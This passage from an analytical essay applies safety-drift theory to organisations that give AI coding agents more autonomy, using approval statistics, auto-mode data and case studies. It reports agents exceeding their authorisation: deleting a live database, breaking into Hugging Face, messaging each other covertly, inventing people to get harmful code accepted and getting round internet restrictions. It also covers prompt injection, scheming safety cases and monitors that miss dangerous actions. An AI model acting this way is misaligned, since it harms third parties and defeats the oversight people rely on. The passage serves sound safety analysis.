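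ETOPS still differed from the earlier cases of drift in ways that people could have checked before any accident:

| Feature | ETOPS | Alaska's jackscrew and Challenger's O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| Measured quantity | Engine shutdowns, counted across the world fleet | Alaska kept no series of wear readings; NASA recorded O-ring damage |
| Absolute criterion | A fixed maximum rate, stricter for longer diversions | People judged new intervals or damage against what they had recently accepted |
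| Independent approval | The FAA approved the aircraft and the airline separately | The FAA approved Alaska's longer intervals without engineering analysis; NASA and its contractor judged the O-rings |
| Way back | Continuing standards and regular reviews | Warnings did not lead Alaska to restore shorter intervals or NASA to stop flying |

An outside regulator is not enough by itself, since the FAA was involved in both airline cases. It required evidence about the engines whose failure it feared in the ETOPS case, but relied on the manufacturer's guidance for the jackscrew.

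Outsiders also had strong reasons to look for faults in ETOPS. Pilots' unions worried about safety, and Airbus opposed immediate approval for the 777, which competed with its four-engine A340. Regulators later dealt with at least part of MIT's criticism by requiring airlines to allow for expected wind and temperature when planning diversions of more than 180 minutes. In 2003, for example, headwinds slowed a United 777 with one engine stopped, and it flew for 177 minutes before landing in Hawaii.

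Airlines had flown millions of ETOPS flights by 2013, and DeSantis concludes that none had crashed because of a danger the rules were meant to address. He excludes a British Airways 777 that came down just short of the runway at Heathrow in 2008 after ice blocked part of its fuel system, because ETOPS does not cover landing. This reading of the rules is fair but generous, since ice in the fuel is a shared cause that could stop both engines far from land.

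Engines were also unusually well suited to this kind of control, because a shutdown is hard to miss and every airline with the same engine adds to the data. Defense Daily calculates that at a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours, 1,000 eight-hour flights a day would produce roughly one shutdown a week. Regulators had no comparable data for the 787's new lithium-ion batteries. Boeing had designed the 787 for ETOPS from the start, but the FAA grounded it after the battery failures of January 2013, the first grounding of an airliner model since 1979.

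## What the models predict when AI autonomy grows in small steps

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, to complete a task. A grant of autonomy is a decision that lets an AI system do something new or work with less human checking. Rasmussen's model long predates these agents, but each part of it has a counterpart in an organisation that uses one.

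Suppose the haulage firm employs three programmers to maintain its online booking system, and they start using an agent that writes code.

### The pressures and the boundary

The cost gradient works much as it did for the lorries. The manager wants more finished work from each programmer, especially if a competitor is already using agents to improve its website.

The effort gradient comes from reviewing and approving what the agent does. Suppose the agent asks a programmer for permission 120 times a day, and he needs 30 seconds to read each request properly. He spends an hour a day on this, or 20 hours in a month of 20 working days. If he refuses one of the month's 2,400 requests, those 20 hours have prevented one mistake. He could cut the time to two hours by glancing at each request for three seconds.

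Managers and programmers both gain from fewer approvals, whereas management and drivers disagreed about longer hours. The manager gets faster work and the programmer gets an easier day, so the model predicts quick movement. The workload boundary is now the amount of the agent's output that people can read. If the agent triples new code and the firm hires nobody, each line gets a third as much attention as before.

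Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* that people often have to choose between approving every step and letting an agent run until it finishes. Someone who is tired of approving steps then has no intermediate setting to switch to.

Users also experiment, as the drivers did. One programmer tries a vaguer instruction, another copies a colleague's permission settings, and a third switches to a broad access key because a narrow one keeps failing.

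The safety boundary is the point beyond which the firm can no longer prevent or repair the agent's mistakes before they do serious harm. Its position depends on what the agent can do, what it can access and how quickly people can intervene. For example, a misread instruction does little damage on a spare copy of the booking system but a lot on the live one.

Wang and colleagues classified 695 reported incidents and concluded that what people can see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation sets up the agent as well as on the underlying AI model. In one case a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds, probably too fast for a supervisor watching the screen to stop it.

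A grant of autonomy can therefore shrink the safety margin in two ways. If the firm drops approvals, its operating point moves toward the boundary. If it also connects the agent to the live system, the boundary itself moves closer, because the same unchecked mistake can now do more harm.

### Six steps for a coding agent

The firm might extend the agent's autonomy like this over a year or two:

| Step | What the agent may do | Why the firm agrees | When a person can first stop a mistake |
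|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Suggest code for a programmer to copy | It saves typing | Before the code enters a file |
| 2 | Edit files, with approval for each edit | Copying wastes time | Before each edit |
| 3 | Run listed commands, such as tests, without asking | These commands have never done any harm | Before any unlisted command |
| 4 | Run any command without approval | The programmer approves nearly everything anyway | While the command is running |
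| 5 | Work unattended overnight | Nobody has interrupted it for weeks | The next morning |
| 6 | Hold the passwords for the live booking system | Staff were only releasing its finished work by hand | After customers notice |

Every reason in the table is locally rational. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five user roles: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The programmer starts as an operator and ends as an observer, although nobody at the firm decided to make that whole change.

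The kind of harm changes as an agent gains autonomy. According to *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents that run computer networks, the main damage at low levels of autonomy is wasted time and bad advice. At high levels it is unsafe changes, late reversals and actions that are hard to audit. The agent could therefore make fewer mistakes every month while the expected harm increases.

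Besides access, the last step can also give an agent a place in the approval process. Wang and colleagues describe how Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated permissions, which let it bypass a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. Those permissions included the engineer's place in the approval process.

### Twenty small grants and 45 pairs

Suppose the manager approves a grant only if it adds at most 10% to the current risk of a serious mistake. Twenty grants that each add the full 10% multiply the original risk by 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7. If each had added 10% of the original risk instead, the total would only have tripled. The rule allows the 6.7-fold increase but does not make it inevitable, since twenty grants that add 3% each would multiply the risk by only about 1.8.

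He would also struggle to detect any single step in the firm's records. Suppose one task in 100 went badly wrong at the start. The firm would have to examine about 163,000 tasks from before the first grant and as many from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.1 in 100 at the usual 5% significance level. About 175 tasks from before the first grant and 175 from after the last would be enough to detect the full rise, to 6.7 in 100, across all 20 grants. The accumulated change is easy to detect, but only if the firm kept records from the beginning and compares recent tasks with them.

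Reviewing permissions one at a time can miss risks that come from combining them. If an agent has ten permissions and someone reviews each one separately, there are 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs that nobody has reviewed. Permission to read customer records may be harmless if the agent cannot send anything outside the firm, and permission to send messages may be harmless if it cannot read anything confidential, but an agent with both can leak the records.

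Reviewing the ten permissions at 20 minutes each takes three hours and 20 minutes, and reviewing all 45 pairs would take another 15 hours. With 20 permissions, there are 190 pairs. Most pairs are harmless, so a sensible reviewer would start with those that combine access to confidential data with a way to send it out. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) includes the general problem in its list of failures, describing it as a sequence of individually permissible actions that together have an unintended consequence.

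Interactions between pairs of permissions also make the first calculation unreliable. The manager may correctly judge that sending messages adds 10% to the risk on its own, but miss that it adds far more for an agent that can already read customer records. The true multiple could then be well above 6.7.

### Five predictions

The migration and drift models lead to five predictions about organisations that use AI agents. None of them gives a date for an accident.

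1. People check less as uneventful use continues. Checking costs effort every day, and each harmless action seems to show that it was unnecessary. Since users may simply have learned which tasks are safe, the best test is a kind of task with no track record. If experienced users check unfamiliar tasks as carefully as newcomers do, the prediction is wrong.

2. Organisations judge each grant against the previous one, as Alaska Airlines did with its maintenance intervals. It would count against this if they regularly compared an agent's current freedom with the original risk assessment, and refused small grants because the total had grown too large.

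3. Separate checks weaken together. The programmer skims the code because automated tests will catch any faults, his colleague lets the tests fall out of date because the programmer reads the code, and the manager delays restricting the agent's network access because both checks exist. The prediction fails if organisations that drop approvals usually improve their tests or tighten access at the same time.

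4. Organisations seldom withdraw a grant unless something has gone wrong. Withdrawing it costs time immediately, while the accident it prevents is invisible. Frequent withdrawals at routine reviews would be evidence against this. A permission that expires and that someone renews the same day would not count as withdrawn.

5. Reviewers lose the understanding they need. A programmer who has stopped writing the booking system's code gets less practice at finding its faults. The firm could plant faults in the agent's work, as it could with the brakes. If programmers who have delegated for a year find as many as those who still write the code themselves, the prediction is wrong.

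Some of these predictions would support the models more than others. Common sense also predicts that people get bored with approving things, so the first prediction adds little by the standard that Rae and colleagues borrowed from Lakatos. The third is more distinctive, because a firm that managed risk sensibly would strengthen one check when it relaxed another.

The fourth prediction could come true simply because the grants were safe and nobody had reason to withdraw them. A better test would look at grants whose original purpose has ended, such as access that was given for a one-week project and is still active a year later. Wang and colleagues treat grants that outlast their conditions as a separate type of failure and assign it 44 of their 695 incidents.

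### Who has applied drift to AI

Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applied one of Leveson's lessons to AI before coding agents were common. The lesson, based on Rasmussen, is that systems tend to migrate toward higher risk and that organisations can predict and detect this. Dobbe recommended audits, investigations of accidents and anomalies, and channels for staff to report problems. He also pointed out that designers and operators form different mental models of how a system behaves, and that organisations need to realign these periodically.

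Dobbe treated migration as established and gave no example of an AI system that had migrated. His closest case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while the driver who was supposed to supervise it was looking at her phone. The NTSB partly blamed Uber's lack of measures against "automation complacency", in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The case resembles the first prediction, but Dobbe's account does not show whether the driver's attention had declined over time.

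*The Architecture of AI Transformation* (2025) describes a similar sequence in customer service. A chatbot first drafts replies for staff, then answers whole categories of enquiry by itself, and may eventually replace a tier of the service. Efficiency justifies each step, but together they erode staff skills and the organisation's ability to learn. This may happen even if the organisation intended to support its staff.

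In December 2025 the programmer Simon Willison (2025) drew attention to an essay by Johann Rehberger, who applied Vaughan's normalization of deviance to companies that let AI systems act on untrusted text. An attacker can hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. Rehberger argued that companies relax or skip human oversight because "it worked last time", and so mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. Past success is even weaker evidence here than it was for the O-rings, because criminals, unlike cold weather, choose their targets and may ignore an agent until it has the password to something valuable.

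*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) applies drift to an AI developer's own staff. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind had published one claiming that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The six outside reviewers described several routes to harm, including one that does not require scheming.

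In this scenario, teams first use AI for low-risk tasks such as unit tests and documentation. As the AI keeps doing good work, they give it more autonomy and less oversight, until it writes most of the new software or automates much of the company's AI research. The staff then no longer understand their own systems well enough to notice problems or intervene. The reviewers call this a functional loss of control and stress that it can happen even if the model has no harmful aims.

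They considered such scenarios "highly plausible" without robust oversight, but they had little information about how Google supervises the model. Their judgement is about what could happen, not a finding that DeepMind has drifted.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of the argument in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. They identify four mechanisms in earlier disasters: pressure to produce, false assurance from past success, a division of work that keeps safety information from those who could act on it, and the erosion of independent oversight. They argue that all four now operate at once in the leading AI companies, which write, carry out and enforce the safety policies meant to restrain them.

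One of their cases, the Boeing 737 MAX, is a close precedent for granting autonomy to AI. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down, at first only in rare situations when the nose was pitched steeply upward. During development, Boeing expanded the software's authority and made it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. In 2018 and 2019, faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on two flights, and both aircraft crashed.

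Barkett and colleagues chose disasters as their cases, and they acknowledge that such cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. They also cite Sedlar and colleagues' review as evidence that the same dynamics occur in every industry examined, but the review cannot support a claim that broad. They are careful about AI companies, conceding that departures of safety staff and revisions of safety policies are as consistent with learning as with normalization.

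One proposed way to distinguish learning from normalization is to compare successive versions of a company's safety policy with events outside the company. Policy changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, whereas if it is normalizing, they should follow competitors' moves and make the policy more permissive. Researchers could make this comparison using public documents, without waiting for an accident. But a rival's new model can be both a competitive threat and new information about what AI systems can do, so timing alone may not show whether the company is learning or normalizing.

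Barkett and colleagues believe their paper is the first sustained application of this literature to frontier AI development. Rehberger's essay used the same concept about nine months earlier, but they may be right if that essay doesn't count as sustained.

### How AI agents differ from lorries and jackscrews

A new AI model can move the safety boundary itself overnight and in either direction, whereas brakes wear gradually and in one direction. The new model may make fewer mistakes, which moves the boundary outward, but it may also get around a restriction that stopped its predecessor, which moves the boundary inward. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* warns that a supplier can update a model and change its behaviour without the customer recording any change.

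Updates also limit what a firm can learn from experience, just as changes to the brake checks did. If the agent completes 100 tasks a month and the supplier replaces the model every month, the upper bound on the failure rate never falls below about 3%.

Agents can search for shortcuts too. In Rasmussen's diagram, people experiment, and their changes usually take weeks to become habits. An agent can try dozens of routes to a result in one night. The agent that deleted the database in nine seconds used an access key issued for managing web addresses that also allowed deletion. Part of the movement toward the boundary can therefore happen within one task, without anyone granting the agent more autonomy.

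Groups of agents might even drift without any human decision along the way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents in a shared environment that keep adapting to one another until their common vocabulary and conventions no longer match the facts or the task that people gave them. This looks like Snook's practical drift, except that Snook's groups drifted apart from one another, while these agents may all agree and still be wrong.

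Identical copies of a model fail in the same way, whereas the firm's 20 drivers have different habits, so one may notice what another misses. If two independent reviewers each miss one in ten of the faults in an agent's work, together they miss one in 100. If both reviewers are copies of the same model and miss the same faults, they still miss one in ten, and the second review makes people more confident without catching more faults. However, a correction to the model can reach every copy at once, while the manager has to persuade 20 drivers one at a time.

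The most encouraging difference is that software permissions can leave a complete record. The haulage firm can only guess how long a driver spent on his brakes, but it can know which permissions the agent had on any date, which commands it ran and how many seconds the programmer took to approve each one. It can also cancel a permission instantly, whereas Alaska Airlines would have had to take aircraft out of service to restore its old maintenance intervals. If drift occurs with AI agents, researchers should be able to measure it far better than they could in shipping or aviation.

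The record shows how long the programmer looked at a request, but not whether he understood it. Cancelling a permission may not fully remove access. In another of Wang and colleagues' cases, Microsoft Copilot went on returning material from code repositories after their owners had made them private. And if the firm has let two of its three programmers go because the agent does their work, cancelling the agent's permissions would leave only one programmer to maintain the booking system.

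Barkett and colleagues point out that an engineer could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour in an AI model is a warning or normal. They also note an advantage for AI companies, which employ many people to study these risks, whereas NASA, Boeing and the nuclear regulator were much less aware of theirs at a comparable stage. Greater awareness helps only if the people studying the risks can delay a release.

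### When small steps earn trust

A defender of the six steps can argue that this is the proper way to come to trust anyone. A new lorry driver drives first with an instructor, then alone on easy routes, and only later over the hill. The alternatives are to give the agent full autonomy at once or to learn nothing about it. Regulators extended the range of twin-engine airliners in steps, and the safety record stayed strong. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* supports part of this case by treating autonomy as a deliberate design choice. Developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before every action.

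This defence is right when experience at one step is evidence about the next, as it often is between the early steps. A bad edit and a bad test command both damage files that the programmer can restore, so months of good edits are a reason to let the agent run tests. But those edits are weak evidence of how the agent will behave with the passwords to the live system, because it has never had the chance to misuse them.

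The firm also has to count the requests the programmer refuses. While he approves each action, an accident-free record reflects both his checks and the agent's behavior, so refusals are the best guide to what the agent would do alone. At 2,400 actions a month, even one refusal in 2,400 implies about one unwanted action a month once the approvals stop. The count is useful only while he still reads the requests. If he starts skimming them, refusals will fall and the agent will seem to have improved.

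Steps also differ from drift in who must supply evidence. Barkett and colleagues distinguish a rollout that continues unless someone shows a failure from one in which each advance requires evidence of safety. They want people who are not responsible for shipping the product to have the power to halt a rollout. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* supports higher autonomy only if controls grow with it, including stricter limits on tools, conditions that trigger a reversal, and better audit records. An organisation that does this does the opposite of what the third prediction describes, because it strengthens some checks as it removes others.

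Small steps are less informative when the effects of a single action can spread widely. Rasmussen wrote in 1997 that information technology was connecting systems so closely that one decision could have rapid effects across the world, as had happened with computerised trading on Wall Street in 1987. He thought this made small local experiments harder to rely on. An agent that behaves well on its own in a booking system may behave differently when other firms' agents are booking there too.

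The haulage firm could let the agent work on a realistic copy of the live system before handing over the passwords. If the agent took 3,000 actions there without a destructive one, the firm could be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that destructive actions occur less than about once in 1,000. At 2,400 actions a month, that still allows more than two a month. To show that they happen less than once a year, the firm would need about 86,400 actions, or three years' work. Unlike a new driver, the agent can be copied, so the firm could instead run 36 copies for a month, provided that they faced varied tasks rather than the same ones.

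## How the predictions compare with the record on AI agents

Coding agents leave the fullest record of how people supervise AI, because the software logs each request for permission and the user's answer. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic and concern its own coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code originally asked before editing a file or running a command, unless the user had turned on automatic approval.

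### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the main study of how supervision changes with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically about 20% of the time, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The increase fits the first prediction, but experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between receiving an instruction and stopping.

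Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If so, oversight has changed form but has not necessarily decreased.

Interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 of them. In 32% of cases, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. In another 19%, the user had enough help already, wanted to do the next step personally or had changed the requirements, none of which involves catching a mistake. In a further 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

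Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges. Part of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default setting they never liked. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, which would leave the more trusting ones in the figures.

Monitoring also works only if the user has time to react. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the agent that deleted a company's database took nine seconds to do it. Among businesses that build their own agents on Claude, people had some involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. People were therefore less often involved in the tasks where a mistake is probably harder to spot.

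The longest stretches of unattended work, measured by the 99.9th percentile of turn length, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth even when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits and ambitions were changing too. The figure declined somewhat from mid-January. The number of users doubled over the following weeks, so newcomers may have hidden a continuing rise among existing users.

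*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides independent data from almost 18,000 coding sessions in more than 700 public software projects. Over eight months, the share of sessions in which the code users kept was almost entirely written by an agent rose from under 20% to over 50%, while the rate at which users interrupted Claude Code stayed stable at about 4.5% of turns.

Those users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after roughly 46% of prompts, and did so about as often when the agent wrote nearly all the code. An objection after the agent's turn can keep bad code out of the finished program, but it cannot restore a deleted database.

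Baumann and colleagues also found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents, compared with 0.12 in code written by people alone. Weaker checking might explain some of the difference, but so might worse code or a different mix of projects. The developers had agreed to publish their logs, so they may be more careful than most, like the aircraft operators in the NBAA study.

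### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's earlier engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August 2026, the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%, although the agents may also have been making fewer bad requests.

A careful user will accept 97 requests in 100 if 97 are safe, so a high acceptance rate does not prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they were still reading some of what it showed them. They seem to have focused on the decisions that shaped the work.

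Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

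This is the best evidence for the first prediction. Learning which commands are safe cannot explain the decline, because the planted command was dangerous whenever it appeared. At 120 requests a day, the haulage firm's programmer would pass the 50th by about lunchtime.

The testers had less reason to care than he does, since they were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The experiment measured a decline within one session, which could be fatigue that disappears overnight. Migration would require the decline to continue from week to week.

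The vendor's commands also went to an automatic check, in which a separate AI model decides whether to allow each action. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers caught six of those 116, but would have caught about 16 if their alertness had been unrelated to the model's misses. Using both checks would therefore have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the 89% stopped by the automatic check alone.

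### What automatic approval had to beat

Anthropic first offered this automatic check, called auto mode, as a research preview to customers on one plan (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). On 14 August 2026 the company made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. On 22 October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week, and it planned to extend the change to large companies.

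The second prediction is that organisations judge each grant against the previous one. Anthropic's criterion was that auto mode be at least as safe as an average user clicking through permission requests, and auto mode easily met it. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode.

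Users who read every request would have been much harder to outperform. In the engineering post, Anthropic reported that its automatic check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic conceded that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The baseline had therefore moved from a user who reads the requests to one who mostly doesn't. Dekker described the same shift at Alaska Airlines. The decision may still be right, because keeping the manual requests would not have made users read them. Anthropic also measured what it was giving up, which Alaska never did. But if the next change only has to be as safe as auto mode, perhaps nobody will compare it with careful review.

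Commercial pressure acted in the same direction. Anthropic reports that business customers who used auto mode completed about 25% more code changes, although this may be because busier teams adopted it sooner.

The third prediction, that separate checks weaken together, fits this case poorly. When Anthropic dropped manual approval, it added the automatic check and a scan for hidden instructions in material Claude reads. Auto mode also ignores users' broadest standing permissions, which would otherwise let an agent run almost any command without asking.

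Users' own settings fit the models better. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created at least one standing permission for commands, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Standing permissions save effort every day, and nothing prompts the user to remove them. Auto mode suspends the broadest ones but doesn't delete them, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

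### From two operators to one

The Uber crash that Dobbe cited shows what can happen when a company comes to depend on one person's attention. The test car hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she walked a bicycle across the road. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The second person had mainly recorded events for the engineers, but could also have noticed a colleague looking at her phone.

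Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere. Uber's software didn't brake hard in emergencies either, because false alarms would have made the car behave erratically. The company relied on the operator to brake instead. A camera in the car recorded her, and managers could have used the recordings to check whether operators were watching the road, but the NTSB found that managers rarely reviewed them.

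The crash fits the third prediction fairly well. The braking decisions made an attentive operator more important, and the staffing decision made it easier for her to stop paying attention. But the emergency braking was off by design, so that protection did not gradually decay.

The case fits the fourth prediction better. After the crash, Uber took three steps that it could have taken before Herzberg died: it put a second person back in the car, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and began to monitor operators in real time.

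### Three sets of incidents in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents in tests at Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took unauthorised actions on computer systems outside the tests. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) compares the incidents using the organisations' own reports and outside investigations.

| Organisation | Missing protections | Why they were missing | What happened |
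|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards used in products; monitoring of the agents' reasoning | OpenAI had not extended customers' protections to internal evaluations | Agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face |
| Anthropic | Isolation from the internet; a list of permitted targets; safeguards used in products | An evaluation partner's setup left internet access open by mistake | Agents reached real systems in four incidents |
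| AISI | Developers' safeguards against cyber attacks; isolation from the internet | AISI chose these conditions for the test | Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |

OpenAI had the clearest early warnings. On 12 May an agent in training left a message for other agents in an internal software store. A team noticed problematic behaviour in late May, but the team's concerns did not lead to an adequate response. Heavy use by the agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and evaluations resumed after only a partial fix.

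The agents were exchanging messages again by 8 July. Between 10 and 12 July, they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security software detected the attack but did not rate it urgent enough to alert the staff on call. The company disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July.

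OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. If so, the missing monitor mattered a great deal. The company now requires staff responding to an alert to pause the activity if they cannot clear it within 30 minutes, so they no longer need proof of danger to stop it.

Anthropic disclosed three of its incidents on 30 July and later found the fourth, which its first search of the records had missed. In the most serious incident, an agent published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed. The agents had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and nobody had listed which systems they were allowed to attack.

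AISI ran its tests from 25 to 28 July, starting four days after OpenAI publicly linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to persuade a volunteer to accept harmful code into a real software project. The volunteer, who was the last safeguard and had not agreed to be part of the test, refused.

### Normalization, misconfiguration or better models

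Barkett and colleagues cite the Hugging Face attack as evidence that the danger they describe at AI companies is no longer hypothetical. Lemieux and Abouzeid found that the incidents resemble those described in theories of organisational failure, including Rasmussen's, but concluded that normalization of deviance "remains a hypothesis". One episode per organisation cannot show that people repeatedly accepted a warning sign, and no available history of decisions is long enough to test the hypothesis.

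Caution about calling the OpenAI case normalization is justified. NASA accepted damaged O-rings repeatedly over four years, whereas at OpenAI about six weeks passed between the first concerns and the attack. An investigator would need records of staff discussing the agents' behaviour and deciding it was acceptable to show normalization. If the concerns never reached anyone with authority to stop the work, Turner's account of lost information would explain the failure better.

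The selection of cases is also a problem. Lemieux and Abouzeid coded 18 incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, but no evaluations that ended safely. Other evaluations may have lacked the same protections without any agent leaving the test. Only AISI's report also counts the uneventful runs.

A configuration mistake is a strong rival explanation for Anthropic's incidents. If the partner's setup had never isolated the agents properly, there was no earlier, safer practice to drift from. But the mistake does not explain why there were so few other protections in case the isolation failed. It also does not fully explain what happened at AISI, where some prompts were wrong but some agents behaved the same way with correct prompts.

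Sudden gains in capability are another possibility, since a test environment that safely contained last year's agents may not contain this year's, even if nobody changes it. The model can matter a lot. In AISI's figures, Claude Mythos 5 took 17 unsanctioned actions in 43 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in 35. The difference is less certain than it looks, because all 19 actions came from only ten runs.

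Newer models are not always more dangerous. When Anthropic recreated its incidents, Mythos 5 acted harmfully in about 80% of runs, and newer models did so in about 30%. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, found signs that agents had been probing public data services for weaknesses since at least 6 March, so the trouble did not begin suddenly in July.

Protections made a large difference too. According to Lemieux and Abouzeid, OpenAI reported a hundredfold reduction when it used the same setup as in its products. The incidents therefore most likely happened because more capable agents were run with weak protections, which can happen without any migration. Showing that practice had migrated would require evidence that these organisations once ran similar evaluations with stronger protections and then relaxed them under pressure of time or cost.

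### Pauses and a shelved release

After the attack, OpenAI moved away from the safety boundary, at least temporarily. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a halt to outside cyber evaluations and a pause of several weeks in riskier training.

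On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI started the large run, an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI then announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

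These pauses, which took time in a very competitive industry, are counterexamples to any claim that organisations move only toward the boundary. But they fit the fourth prediction, since each followed an incident. Researchers could also use them to test Cook and Rasmussen's expectation that tightened limits gradually loosen again, but only if they know which safeguards remained in place a year or two after training resumed.

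OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra fits the predictions less well, because the company acted on a test result before the public had used the model. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. However, OpenAI was declining to grant new autonomy rather than withdrawing autonomy it had already granted, and the summer's incidents had made everyone more alert.

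The same company can also restrict one kind of work while giving agents more freedom in another. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August, the same month it announced its own pauses, and extended it in October. If auto mode is safer than the manual approval it replaced, both moves were away from the boundary.

### Results for each prediction

No study has tested the fifth prediction, that reviewers lose the understanding they need. The testers who approved dangerous commands had stopped paying attention, which is different from having lost the skill to recognise dangerous ones.

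| Prediction | Evidence for | Evidence against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People check less as uneventful use continues | Automatic approval doubles with experience; testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session | Experienced users interrupt more; users still reject 39% of plans | Partly supported |
| 2. Organisations judge each grant against the previous one | Anthropic compared auto mode with inattentive users | Anthropic also published how it compares with careful review | Supported in one case |
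| 3. Separate checks weaken together | Uber relied on one operator for emergency braking and removed her colleague | Anthropic added new checks when it dropped manual approval | Contradicted in one case, partly supported in another |
| 4. Organisations seldom withdraw a grant unless something has gone wrong | Uber restored the second operator after a death; OpenAI paused training after incidents | OpenAI shelved a release after internal tests | Mostly supported, from few cases |
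| 5. Reviewers lose the understanding they need | None | None | Untested |
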